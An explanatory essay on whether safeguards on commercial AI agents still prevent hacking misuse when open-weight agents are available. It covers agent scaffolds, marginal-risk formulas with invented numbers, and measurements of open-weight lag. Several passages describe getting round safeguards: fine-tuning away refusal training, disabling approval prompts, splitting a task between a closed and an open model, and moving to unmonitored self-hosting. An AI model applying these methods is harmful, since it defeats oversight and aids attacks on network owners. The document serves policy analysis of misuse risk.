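# Do safeguards on commercial AI agents reduce misuse when open-weight agents are freely available?

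## Commercial agents, open-weight agents and the question between them

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses each action and ordinary software carries it out. Given a goal such as "find out why this program crashes and fix it", an agent opens files and web pages, types commands, reads the results and continues until it finishes or gives up. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others sell such agents. An agent that can find and repair a flaw in a program can often exploit the flaw too, so these companies put a good deal of work into stopping customers from using their agents for crime. But anyone can also download a free open-weight model and free software, build an agent from them, and run it on a machine that nobody else monitors. The question is how much harm the companies' safeguards still prevent when people have that alternative. Most of the hard evidence concerns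 hacking.

### The parts of an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. A scaffold (also called an agent framework or harness) is the software that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop of actions. At the start of a task, the scaffold sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool, such as a browser or a command line for running code. The model returns either an answer or a structured request to use a tool. If the request is to run a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back to the model, which generates the next step. A long task can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

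The word "open" means something different for the scaffold and for the model. An open scaffold is free software that anyone can read and change. An open model is one whose weights are public. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define weights as the mathematical parameters with which a model processes inputs and generates outputs, and they call a model "open-weight" when anyone can download them. Most such models are not open source in the usual sense, since their developers keep the training code and data private. A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a licensed partner controls, and customers only send requests.

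An agent in a free scaffold is not open if the model inside it is commercial. Someone who runs Anthropic's Claude in a free scaffold still sends every request to servers where Anthropic's rules apply. The relevant case here is an open-weight model in a free scaffold, which a user can run in two ways. The first is to self-host the model on hardware they control, and NVIDIA tells prospective users that no data then leaves the machine unless they add outside services. The second is to pay a hosting company to run the same weights, which costs less at first but sends the requests to someone else's computers.

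### OpenClaw and Hermes Agent

OpenClaw is one of two free scaffolds that come up repeatedly in this subject. It is a personal agent that runs on Mac, Windows or Linux and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It browses the web, fills in forms, reads and writes files, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and remembers earlier conversations. Peter Steinberger created it, and a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now employs the core team and releases the software under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use or alteration. Steinberger works at OpenAI, which donates to the foundation, though the foundation says that donors do not direct the project. By default, an installation sends the foundation only a daily version check, which users can turn off, so OpenClaw's developers cannot see how anyone uses it.

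*Hermes Agent* comes from Nous Research, a laboratory that trains its own models. It lists 47 built-in tools, including web browsing and code execution. The agent can work to a schedule, hand parts of a job to subagents that run in parallel, and run on a five-dollar rented server. Nous Research also releases the agent under the MIT licence.

Both scaffolds work with almost any model. Nous Research's *LLM and Model Providers* gives instructions for closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for open-weight models at hosting companies such as Fireworks AI and NovitaAI, and for models that users run themselves with programs like Ollama and vLLM. A user who has set up several models can switch between them mid-chat with a short command. OpenClaw can also switch automatically. OpenClaw's *Local models* includes a sample configuration that tries a Claude model first and falls back to a model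 on the user's own machine if the provider returns an error. The files and the agent's memory stay on the user's computer whichever model is in use.

Both also have approval prompts, which stop the agent before a command and ask the user for permission, but these are not safeguards against misuse. OpenClaw turns them off by default. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, commands on the user's own machine need neither the user's approval nor a place on a list of permitted commands, although a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code) blocks commands by default. The May 2026 edition of *Exec approvals* called running without prompts "YOLO mode" and explicitly listed it as the default. In a blog post that month, *Safer Than YOLO*, OpenClaw's developers offered an optional mode in which a model reviews doubtful commands, but they did not change the default.

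Hermes is stricter by default. According to Nous Research's *Security*, it compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns. If a command matches, a second model approves it, refuses it or passes it to the user. A start-up flag, a command typed mid-session or an environment variable can turn all of this off. A few commands, such as erasing the entire file system, stay blocked whatever the settings, but those blocks protect only the computer running Hermes, not one it might be attacking.

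Approval prompts protect users from their agent's mistakes, but they don't stop a user with criminal intentions, who will just approve. This is also true of commercial products. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with the company's coding agent start with permission checks bypassed, and that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests.

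### What is left of each safeguard after release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) groups technical safeguards into those applied in training, those built into the finished product, and monitoring after deployment. To limit misuse, developers layer these safeguards so that a later one can catch what an earlier one misses. Publishing a model's weights removes most of them, because only the safeguards built in during training are released with the model.

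| Safeguard | Closed agent | Open-weight model at a hosting company | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Active, though some users talk the model round it | Active if the company serves the original weights | Present in the download, but users can train it away |
| Input and output classifiers | Developer runs them on its servers | Company can run its own | Absent unless the user installs them |
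| Account monitoring | Developer sees the account's requests | Company can see its own customers' requests | No provider sees anything |
| Bans | User loses the model | User loses one supplier of the model | Nobody can impose one |
| Vetted access | Developer chooses who gets fewer restrictions | Company can check identities, but the weights are public anyway | No effect |
| Withdrawal of a model | Developer can switch it off for everyone | Company can stop serving it | Existing copies keep working |

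Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads them gets the safeguard too, but can remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make the work difficult. At present it is not very difficult. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that even training methods meant to resist such tampering can be undone in minutes with dozens of examples. Users don't have to do this themselves, since Casper and colleagues note that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned to disable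 the safeguards.

Classifiers are separate programs that read requests and replies and block the ones that look harmful. A developer can publish them alongside a model's weights, but users don't have to run them. The UK AI Security Institute still sees some value in publishing them, because they can help prevent accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and because some businesses want to build them into their own products.

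Monitoring covers a longer stretch of behaviour. A single request to list the machines on a network reveals very little, but a week of such requests from one account may look a lot like an attack in progress. A hosting company is technically as well placed to notice this as the developer of a closed agent, because the requests arrive on its machines, but it decides whether to monitor them. It is less able to act on what it finds, because a banned customer can buy access to the same model from another host. The Hermes instructions from Nous Research list Kimi models as available from their developer, Moonshot, and also from Fireworks AI and NovitaAI. A user can also rent bare computing power and load the weights onto it. The cloud company then has the customer's name and payment details but would not ordinarily read the traffic, so this arrangement is much closer to self-hosting.

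Vetted access means giving approved users, such as security firms, a version of the model with fewer restrictions. Once the weights are public, anyone can make that version. A developer can delay this by releasing the model to progressively larger groups, but the vetting ends at full release.

Closed and open-weight models differ most sharply in whether their developer can withdraw them, which Casper and colleagues illustrate with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI can't do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. Download sites can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but anyone who kept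 a copy can still run it or pass it on.

Developers can also filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material, a safeguard that still works when users host the model themselves because there is no hidden ability for fine-tuning to unlock. The UK AI Security Institute rates this among the most important techniques for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether it can work where harmful and useful abilities are closely intertwined. They give the example of hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

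### The two claims

Nobody in this dispute need deny any of that. They disagree about what follows for the safeguards on closed agents.

One side says that blocked users simply switch to open-weight agents. Suppose a commercial agent refuses to help someone break into a company's network. That person can select an open-weight model with one command and continue in the same scaffold, with the same tools and notes. The break-in goes ahead, perhaps a little more clumsily, and the commercial developer, which might have noticed the account and warned the victim, can no longer see the activity. The users who don't switch include a security tester whose employer permits only approved suppliers, and a student who drops a legitimate project after a refusal. On this account, safeguards stop the people least determined to misuse an agent, while honest customers face refusals and identity checks and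 the public gains almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues lend this some support when they observe that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern.

The other side argues that switching to an open-weight agent involves far more than typing a command. The substitute is usually a weaker model, and small weaknesses add up over an agent's many steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task in about 60% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time completes it in about 22%. Real agents correct some of their errors, so this example exaggerates the effect, but the direction is right. An attacker who loses half a year to a worse tool, or gets caught because of it, does less harm than they otherwise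 would have.

The cost of hardware also matters. In May 2026 OpenClaw's *Local models* recommended at least two top-specification Mac Studio computers or equivalent graphics hardware, at $30,000 or more, for running an agent comfortably at home. By October the developers had dropped that figure, and the smallest set-up that OpenClaw manages for its users needs 8 gigabytes of memory, but such a machine runs a small model. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends models of 9 to 12 billion parameters for graphics cards with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory, and one of 27 billion for cards with 24 gigabytes or more. The leading open-weight models are many times larger.

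Self-hosting takes skill and time as well. Much of the current OpenClaw guide to local models covers troubleshooting, such as what to do when a model prints a tool request as plain text, so that nothing happens, or runs out of room for the transcript. OpenClaw's developers warn that a model that answers a short prompt may still fail at an agent's work. Using a hosting company avoids most of these problems and the expense of hardware, but the user is then again sending requests to a business that can read them, keep records and close the account. On this view, a would-be criminal can get a strong, cheap open agent through a hosting company or a private one by self-hosting, but it is hard to get one that is strong, cheap and private.

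The two claims can both be true, of different people. A well-funded criminal group can buy the hardware to run an open-weight agent and hire someone to operate it, while a bored teenager may stop at a commercial agent's first refusal. The effect of safeguards therefore depends largely on who does the damage and how much worse the open-weight substitute is. It also depends on timing, since even a safeguard that every attacker will eventually get round may hold for the months in which only closed models have a dangerous ability, and defenders can use those months to repair their systems. Researchers usually approach such questions through marginal risk, the harm a system adds beyond what people could already do by other means. They developed the idea to judge whether releasing a model makes things worse, but here it has to be used to judge what harm restricting a model still prevents.

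## How marginal-risk reasoning works, with an example in numbers

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring an open model's marginal risk, which is the risk of deliberate misuse it adds beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already allow. Earlier arguments over publishing model weights lacked this comparison. A researcher would show that an open model could write a convincing phishing email or describe a dangerous pathogen, without checking whether a criminal could get the same thing from a search engine.

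### Six steps for judging a release

The method has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues apply it to cases including automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software.

The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would do what and with what resources. In this case the attackers range from lone hackers to states. The analyst then assesses the risk that exists without open models. This risk was already considerable, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them. Attackers also had fuzzers (programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks) and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. Next, the analyst lists existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own systems, layer protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and pay outsiders to report bugs.

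The analyst doesn't look for evidence of marginal risk until the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer in this respect, since looking for flaws is a normal part of security work and a provider can't easily tell which customers mean harm. Fifth, the analyst considers how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Models could help defenders do this. Researchers had already used models to extend a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and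 defence.

They concluded that open models added little risk of this kind. They used the same steps to assess sexualised images of real people made without consent and reached the opposite conclusion, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, many such models ran on a phone or laptop, and there were already known victims. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six could still be right, but they don't establish on their own that open models add risk.

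The conclusion about hacking dates from February 2024, and it would be a mistake to apply it to current agents. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two closed models in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has recorded. Those jumps cast doubt on the assumption about attack and defence, but the method doesn't depend on the old conclusion. That conclusion was never very secure. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reviewed the same question in 2024, and its *Public Safety* describes the marginal risk for hacking as unclear and likely to vary with the type of attack and what the attackers could already do. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still called it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

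### The same reasoning applied to a safeguard

Kapoor and colleagues note that an analyst can choose other baselines, including a closed model whose safeguards sometimes fail. This means the analyst can use the method to judge safeguards as well as the release of open models. For a release, the analyst compares a world that has the open model with one that doesn't. For a safeguard on a closed agent, the comparison is between worlds with and without the safeguard, and open agents exist in both.

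| Step | Judging the release of an open model | Judging a safeguard on a closed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the open model, and how | Who would misuse the closed agent, and how |
| Existing risk | Harm these people can do without open models | Harm these people can do with open agents, or with no AI |
| Existing defences | Spam filters, software repairs, police | The same, plus the developer's other safeguards |
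| Marginal effect | Harm the release adds | Harm the safeguard prevents once blocked users have switched |
| Ease of defence | Whether defenders can adapt to the new harm | What defenders can repair while the safeguard holds |
| Uncertainty | How abilities and costs will change | The same, plus how many blocked users switch |

The fourth row is the important one, and it can be written as a formula. Suppose N people want to break into company networks and would start with a closed agent. The safeguards block a share b of them. Of the blocked people, a share s switch to an open agent and succeed at rate p_o, while the rest carry on without AI and succeed at rate p_0. If the safeguards had let them through, they would have succeeded at rate p_c. Then:

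Attacks prevented = N × b × (p_c − s × p_o − (1 − s) × p_0)

The part in brackets is the drop in a blocked person's average chance of success.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. Let N = 1,000, b = 0.6, p_c = 0.10, p_o = 0.04, p_0 = 0.01 and s = 0.7.

Without safeguards, 100 attacks succeed. With them, 400 people still get through and carry out 40 successful attacks. The other 600 are blocked. Of these, 420 switch to an open agent and succeed about 17 times, and 180 go without AI and succeed about twice. The total is about 59, so the safeguards prevent about 41 of the 100 attacks. A company that assumed everyone it blocked gave up would claim 60, but about 19 of those attacks happen anyway.

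If open agents become as good as the closed one, p_o rises to 0.10. The safeguards then prevent about 16 attacks, all by the 180 people who don't switch, because the 420 who do switch lose nothing. As long as open agents are no better than the closed one, and the closed one is better than nothing, a safeguard that blocks anyone prevents zero attacks only if everyone switches to an equally good open agent. If everyone switches while p_o is still 0.04, the safeguards prevent 36 attacks.

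The same numbers also give the marginal risk of releasing the open agent. If no open agent existed, all 600 blocked people would have to work without AI, and the safeguards would prevent 54 attacks. An open agent with a success rate of 0.04 cuts that to 41, so its release adds about 13 attacks. Releasing one with a success rate of 0.10 adds about 38. Among the people the formula covers, every attack an open release adds is one the closed safeguards no longer prevent. The formula excludes people who would have started with an open agent, because safeguards on closed agents never affect them.

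The result can be negative, meaning that refusals increase the number of successful attacks. So far p_c has been the success rate with no safeguards, but a company may also monitor accounts, in which case the alternative to refusing a customer is serving them under monitoring. Suppose monitoring would foil half the attacks, which lowers p_c to 0.05, while open agents succeed at a rate of 0.06 and every blocked user switches to one. Refusing the 600 people then leads to 6 more successful attacks than serving them would have. This makes precise the complaint that refusals drive criminals to places where nobody can see them. A negative result requires very good monitoring, near-universal switching and strong open agents all at once, but none of these is impossible.

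A single share b also oversimplifies blocking, because most safeguards slow misuse before they make it impossible. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could measure this delay. Testers try to get an AI assistant to answer harmful requests, and the developer records how long they need, adding time for each account ban they would have received. The developer also estimates how a novice's chance of causing serious harm rises with the time spent, and how long novices are willing to keep trying. Safeguards raise the time needed for any given chance of success, so some people give up and others run out of time before they finish. In this model, b is calculated from the time safeguards add and how long people will keep trying.

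Some of the other quantities are easier to estimate than s, because a developer that bans an account usually learns nothing about what its owner does next. Researchers can roughly measure p_c and p_o by running both kinds of agent on a cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attacks. For p_0, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends starting from historical frequencies and incident reports and having experts in the field revise the estimates.

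### Novices, criminal groups and states

Zhang (2026) criticises risk assessments for routinely leaving their assumptions about attackers unstated. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that assessors specify six attacker characteristics in advance: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. All six affect how easily a blocked user can switch. The table below changes only s and keeps every other invented number the same.

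| Type of misuser | Share who switch (s) | Attacks prevented if p_o = 0.04 | Attacks prevented if p_o = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.2 | 50 | 43 |
| Criminal group | 0.7 | 41 | 16 |
| State | 1.0 | 36 | 0 |

While open agents are weak, who switches matters fairly little, because switching doesn't help much. It matters far more once open agents are as good as closed ones, so an estimate of s that was good enough one year may be far too rough the next.

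The low figure for novices reflects the obstacles to switching. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists conditions under which one company could drop its safeguards without increasing misuse when an equally capable but riskier model is already available. Criminals would have to know about that model and be able to switch to it easily. The paper calls both conditions questionable, particularly because moving from a closed model to an open one could be costly. These obstacles matter less to a criminal group, which can pay for a set-up once and use it for years. A state already has the staff and hardware, and has its own reasons to avoid sending its plans to a foreign company's servers, so it may never start with a closed agent.

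But the novice's figure can change quickly. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and argue that the links between these groups matter more than any group alone. One professional team can supply everyone else with models that no longer refuse harmful requests, though the largest models are still hard to run, which favours well-resourced actors.

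The other quantities vary with the attacker too. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, suggests that open-weight models let people with basic skills attempt attacks they otherwise couldn't, while mainly giving criminal groups scale and speed and adding to what a state's experts can already do. So p_0 is close to zero for a novice and high for a state. States are also harder to block. If a state makes 1,000 attempts, with b = 0.2, p_c = 0.30, p_o = 0.27, p_0 = 0.25 and s = 1, the safeguards prevent 6 of the 300 attacks that would succeed without them, or 2%.

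Those 6 matter even though the percentage is small. If one attack by a state does as much damage as 100 attacks by novices, preventing 6 avoids as much damage as preventing 600 novice attacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates the general point by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A complete estimate would apply the formula to each type of attacker separately, multiply by the damage a typical attack does, and add up the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI as a whole. It models scenarios such as phishing by low-level attackers and ransomware by more capable ones separately, and compares each with a baseline in which nobody benefits from AI.

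All of these figures also depend on attackers' skill, persistence and budget. The people whom safeguards block are probably worse at hacking than the people who get through. If the 600 blocked people in the original example had only half the assumed chance of success by every route, the safeguards would prevent about 21 attacks, even if the more skilled 400 succeeded often enough to keep the total without safeguards at 100. Someone who makes three independent attempts, each with a 4% chance of success, has about an 11.5% chance of succeeding at least once, so an attacker with a cheap open agent may make up for its weakness by trying more targets. The success rates therefore have to cover everything an attacker can do with a given budget, and AISI found that the open-weight models it tested cost much less to run than closed models of similar ability.

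People can also combine models. Williams and colleagues think two models with different strengths would probably help a criminal more than one would. A blocked user might split the job, sending the innocent-looking pieces to the closed agent and the rest to an open model, and so succeed more often than with the open model alone. But if an unrestricted closed agent and an open one work better together than either does alone, restricting the closed agent still prevents some attacks even when the two are equally good.

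### What a few months are worth

The example so far describes a single moment, but p_o rises as open models improve. Open agents take L months to match a particular ability of a closed agent. AISI currently estimates that L is 4 to 7 months for hacking.

Suppose 1,000 new people try to misuse the closed agent each month. The safeguards prevent 41 attacks a month while open agents succeed at a rate of 0.04, and 16 a month after open agents catch up. Each month of lag therefore prevents about 25 additional attacks, and six months prevent about 151. If all the attackers switch to open agents, the safeguards prevent 36 attacks a month during the lag and none afterward, so direct prevention lasts exactly L months. In reality, the open agents' success rate, p_o, climbs gradually, so some of this prevention is lost before the lag ends.

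The larger benefit may come from what defenders do before open agents catch up. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Suppose defenders use six months of it to find and permanently repair enough flaws to reduce every success rate by a quarter. Once open agents have caught up, about 63 attacks a month would succeed despite the safeguards, instead of about 84. That is 21 fewer a month, or about 250 fewer in the first year, which is more than the gap prevented directly. The repairs also protect against people who started with an open agent, whom the closed developer could never have blocked.

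This argument also has conditions. Defenders would have made some of the repairs eventually, so the lead time should get credit only for how much sooner those repairs happen. A repair published by a software developer protects only the companies that install it. The safeguards also have to work during the lead time, because someone who gets past them in the first week has the new ability while most flaws are still unrepaired. Defenders need access as well, because they will make few repairs during the lead time if the safeguards block them. This is a reason to give vetted security firms a less restricted version.

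By the time open agents catch up with one ability, closed agents will have gained others. If the lag stays steady, there are always some abilities that only closed models have, and safeguards on those keep preventing attacks. But the abilities that have already spread remain available to attackers. According to Tse and colleagues, the net effect depends on whether defences improve faster than open-weight abilities spread to attackers.

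### Choosing the baseline

The most common criticism of marginal risk is that an analyst can get almost any answer by changing the comparison. The invented example supports this criticism. With the safeguards in place, about 59 attacks succeed, which is 41 fewer than if the same agent had no safeguards. It is also 28 more than if the closed agent didn't exist and its would-be misusers turned to open agents and their own skills in the same proportions, and 49 more than in a world without AI. A company could report the 41 and a critic could report the 49, and both figures would be correct.

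Developers use different baselines. Williams and colleagues mention human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found the policies inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

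The right baseline depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding whether to keep a safeguard needs to know what would happen without it, given the open agents that already exist. Using a world without AI as the baseline would credit the safeguard with preventing attacks that happen anyway. The comparison with a world without AI is needed to decide whether society should accept the total danger from AI, and a safeguard's marginal value has little bearing on that decision.

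### Drift from one release to the next

Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one when each release moves the baseline, even if everyone is open about it. Suppose six developers each release an open agent in turn, and each release raises p_o by 0.01. In the example, every release adds about 4 successful attacks to a total of 59 or more, so each developer can honestly describe its contribution as small. Together, the six releases raise p_o from 0.04 to 0.10 and add 25 attacks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope and argues that developers of open-weight models should not justify a release by comparing it with their own previous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the same process to the boiling frog, since total risk rises without anyone detecting it.

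*marginal risk is bs*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, adds that a developer can stay under any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. The problem gets worse with more developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month, though no single company's increase looks alarming.

Defenders of marginal reasoning can answer that the subtraction is still correct and the mistake is resetting the limit after each release. The remedy would be to limit the total increase in risk over a set period. Tse and colleagues accept that small increases compound, and they recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. Williams and colleagues briefly mention another remedy from European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one. This rule also compares a new system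 with what already exists, but it only allows risk to stay level or fall.

However, someone has to set the total for a budget, and developers have mostly avoided doing so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on whether they define the risk they will tolerate in terms outsiders can verify, and every company got less than 25%.

### When every developer points to another

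A competitor's closed agent with weaker safeguards can also be a substitute for a closed agent. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six companies' safety policies refer in some way to competitors' models when they discuss risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that, with such comparisons, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Extending the example shows how this happens. Suppose two companies sell equally good closed agents, each has 1,000 would-be misusers, and their safeguards would block the same kinds of people. If both companies have safeguards, blocked users have to fall back on open agents or on no AI, and the safeguards prevent about 83 attacks in total. If only one company has them, the 70% of its blocked users who switch go to the other company and lose nothing, so its safeguards prevent about 16. A company that assumes the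 other will have no safeguards therefore expects its own to prevent about 16 attacks, and may decide that they aren't worth the expense. If both companies decide this, they fail to prevent the roughly 83 attacks that safeguards at both would have stopped, even though each calculated correctly.

Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who develops a fatal disease after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could truthfully argue that the worker would have died anyway, but courts in some places would still hold every owner liable. *marginal risk is bs* makes the moral objection more bluntly, saying that if a laboratory risks causing a pandemic through poor security, the existence of another equally careless laboratory obviously doesn't make this acceptable.

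A company can reasonably treat open weights that already exist as a fixed fact, because nobody can recall a published model. But competitors' safeguards and future releases of weights are still choices, which companies can try to change through agreements and governments can change through law. A company that says "our rivals would do it anyway" is usually treating one of these open decisions as if it were fixed. It makes sense to calculate marginal value against what nobody can undo, and to judge decisions that are still open by their joint effect.

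### Rare and very large harms

The formula counts successful attacks and weights them equally. This suits phishing and small thefts fairly well, but a single rare event could outweigh all of them. Suppose the 41 attacks prevented in the example are a year's total and would have cost $50,000 each. Preventing them is worth about $2 million. A safeguard that reduced the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 would be worth $10 million, but nobody could confirm from incident records that it had worked. The method also cannot assess harms that no one has thought of, a limit that Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge.

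Marginal risk is still easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams and colleagues point out that the absolute probability of a catastrophe is very hard to estimate, because such events are rare and there is little evidence, while testers can compare two models directly. But measuring a difference between models doesn't establish how much that difference matters. It seems better to use the formula for frequent crimes and set fixed limits for the worst outcomes. Tse and colleagues do something like this by defining "red lines", outcomes that they treat as unacceptable whatever other models can do.

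Substitution may also be less of a problem for the most ambitious attacks. In the earlier illustration, the more reliable of two agents finished a 50-step task nearly three times as often as the other. Over 200 steps, it would succeed in about 13% of attempts, and the weaker one in about 0.2%. Agents that correct their own mistakes would narrow this difference, and a state can have experts take over when the agent gets stuck. But if very damaging attacks are usually long and difficult, a modest weakness in open agents could matter most for those attacks.

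### Costs to honest users

Kapoor and colleagues state that their method provides no way to weigh benefits against risks. The formula here has the same limitation. A company could increase b to 1 by refusing every request that mentions a network, and the result would show a gain with no loss.

The cost to honest users is the number of honest users, times the share the safeguards wrongly block, times the average loss per blocked user. Suppose the company has 100,000 honest customers doing security work, the safeguards wrongly block 5% of them, and each of those loses $200 worth of time in a year. The cost is $1 million, against a benefit of about $2 million from the 41 prevented attacks. When open agents catch up and the safeguards prevent only 16 attacks, the benefit falls to about $0.8 million, which is less than the cost. The safeguards could therefore stop being worthwhile within six months,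 even if they work as well as before.

Honest users can switch to open agents too. If a blocked security tester finishes the job with an open agent and recovers half the loss, the cost falls to $500,000 and the safeguards are worth keeping again. Anyone who argues that switching makes safeguards useless against criminals should accept that it also reduces the burden on everyone else. Honest users may find it harder to switch than criminals do, though, because some employers allow only approved suppliers.

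Some of the harm that safeguards do to legitimate users can also lead to more attacks. When a refusal stops a defender from finding a flaw, the flaw stays open to every attacker, including those who use open agents. This is a particular problem in hacking because, as Kapoor and colleagues observed, a request to find flaws looks much the same whoever makes it, so a developer that blocks more attackers will usually block more defenders too. Vetted access can reduce this conflict, but it requires identity checks and excludes people who can't pass them.

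## Tests of how far open-weight agents trail closed ones

Estimates of the lag in 2026 run from about two to ten months. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers calculate the lag.

### How researchers calculate a lag

An analyst gives many models the same tests and records the best score any closed model had reached by each date. The analyst then finds the date when closed models first passed a given open-weight model's score.

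The research institute Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

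"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI re-estimated every score on many random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a little below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached five months earlier. Under the 5% rule the two can count as level, and the lag is then measured only from the later date when a clearly better closed model appeared. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, Kimi K2.6 was still behind Gemini 3 Pro and its lag was at least five months. Across the whole period, this stricter rule raises the average lag from four months to six.

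The measured lag also depends on the day it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Suppose a new open-weight leader comes out every three months and is two months behind at release. The lag then climbs from two months to five before dropping back, and averages three and a half. The lag at release is the figure needed to estimate how long defenders have before an ability spreads. The average over all days is a better guide to the tools attackers have on a typical day.

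Another method sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Applied to 17 benchmarks in 2026, this method gives a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public and 8 to 10 months where they are private.

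These figures are higher than Epoch AI's partly because a new open-weight model often crosses several thresholds at once, including some that closed models crossed long before. Kimi K2.5 crossed one threshold about ten months after closed models did, although its overall lag was shorter.

Another explanation for the difference between public and private tests is that developers can tune a model to tests they can see, or let the questions slip into its training data. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably do more of this tuning, and gives this as a reason its own estimate of the gap may be too low. Private tests, however, can overstate the gap. Testers don't want to send private questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so they use other hosting companies, which sometimes run a model slightly wrongly and lower its score. For judging misuse, the private figure is probably still the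 better guide, because an attacker gains nothing from a high score on a public benchmark, and one who rents from a careless host gets the same degraded model.

The estimated lag for a single model can vary by months depending on the choice of benchmarks. Using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, to Claude 3 Opus and gives a lag of 9.8 months. SemiAnalysis, which scales each model's results against the best of its period, found DeepSeek V3 nearly level with GPT-4o, released about seven months earlier.

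These methods all measure how long open-weight models took to reach abilities they now have. When a closed model gains a new ability, nobody can calculate the lag for it until an open-weight model has it too.

### The general lag in December 2026

The most recent general figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used another Artificial Analysis index, designed to keep the same scale over time. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. On 3 December, 29 days later, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 against Kimi's 337.

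Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones at release has risen and fallen since 2024. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. It was 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which came out on 1 December. The best open-weight option for a company that allows only American models is therefore about six months behind, but criminals can also use Chinese models.

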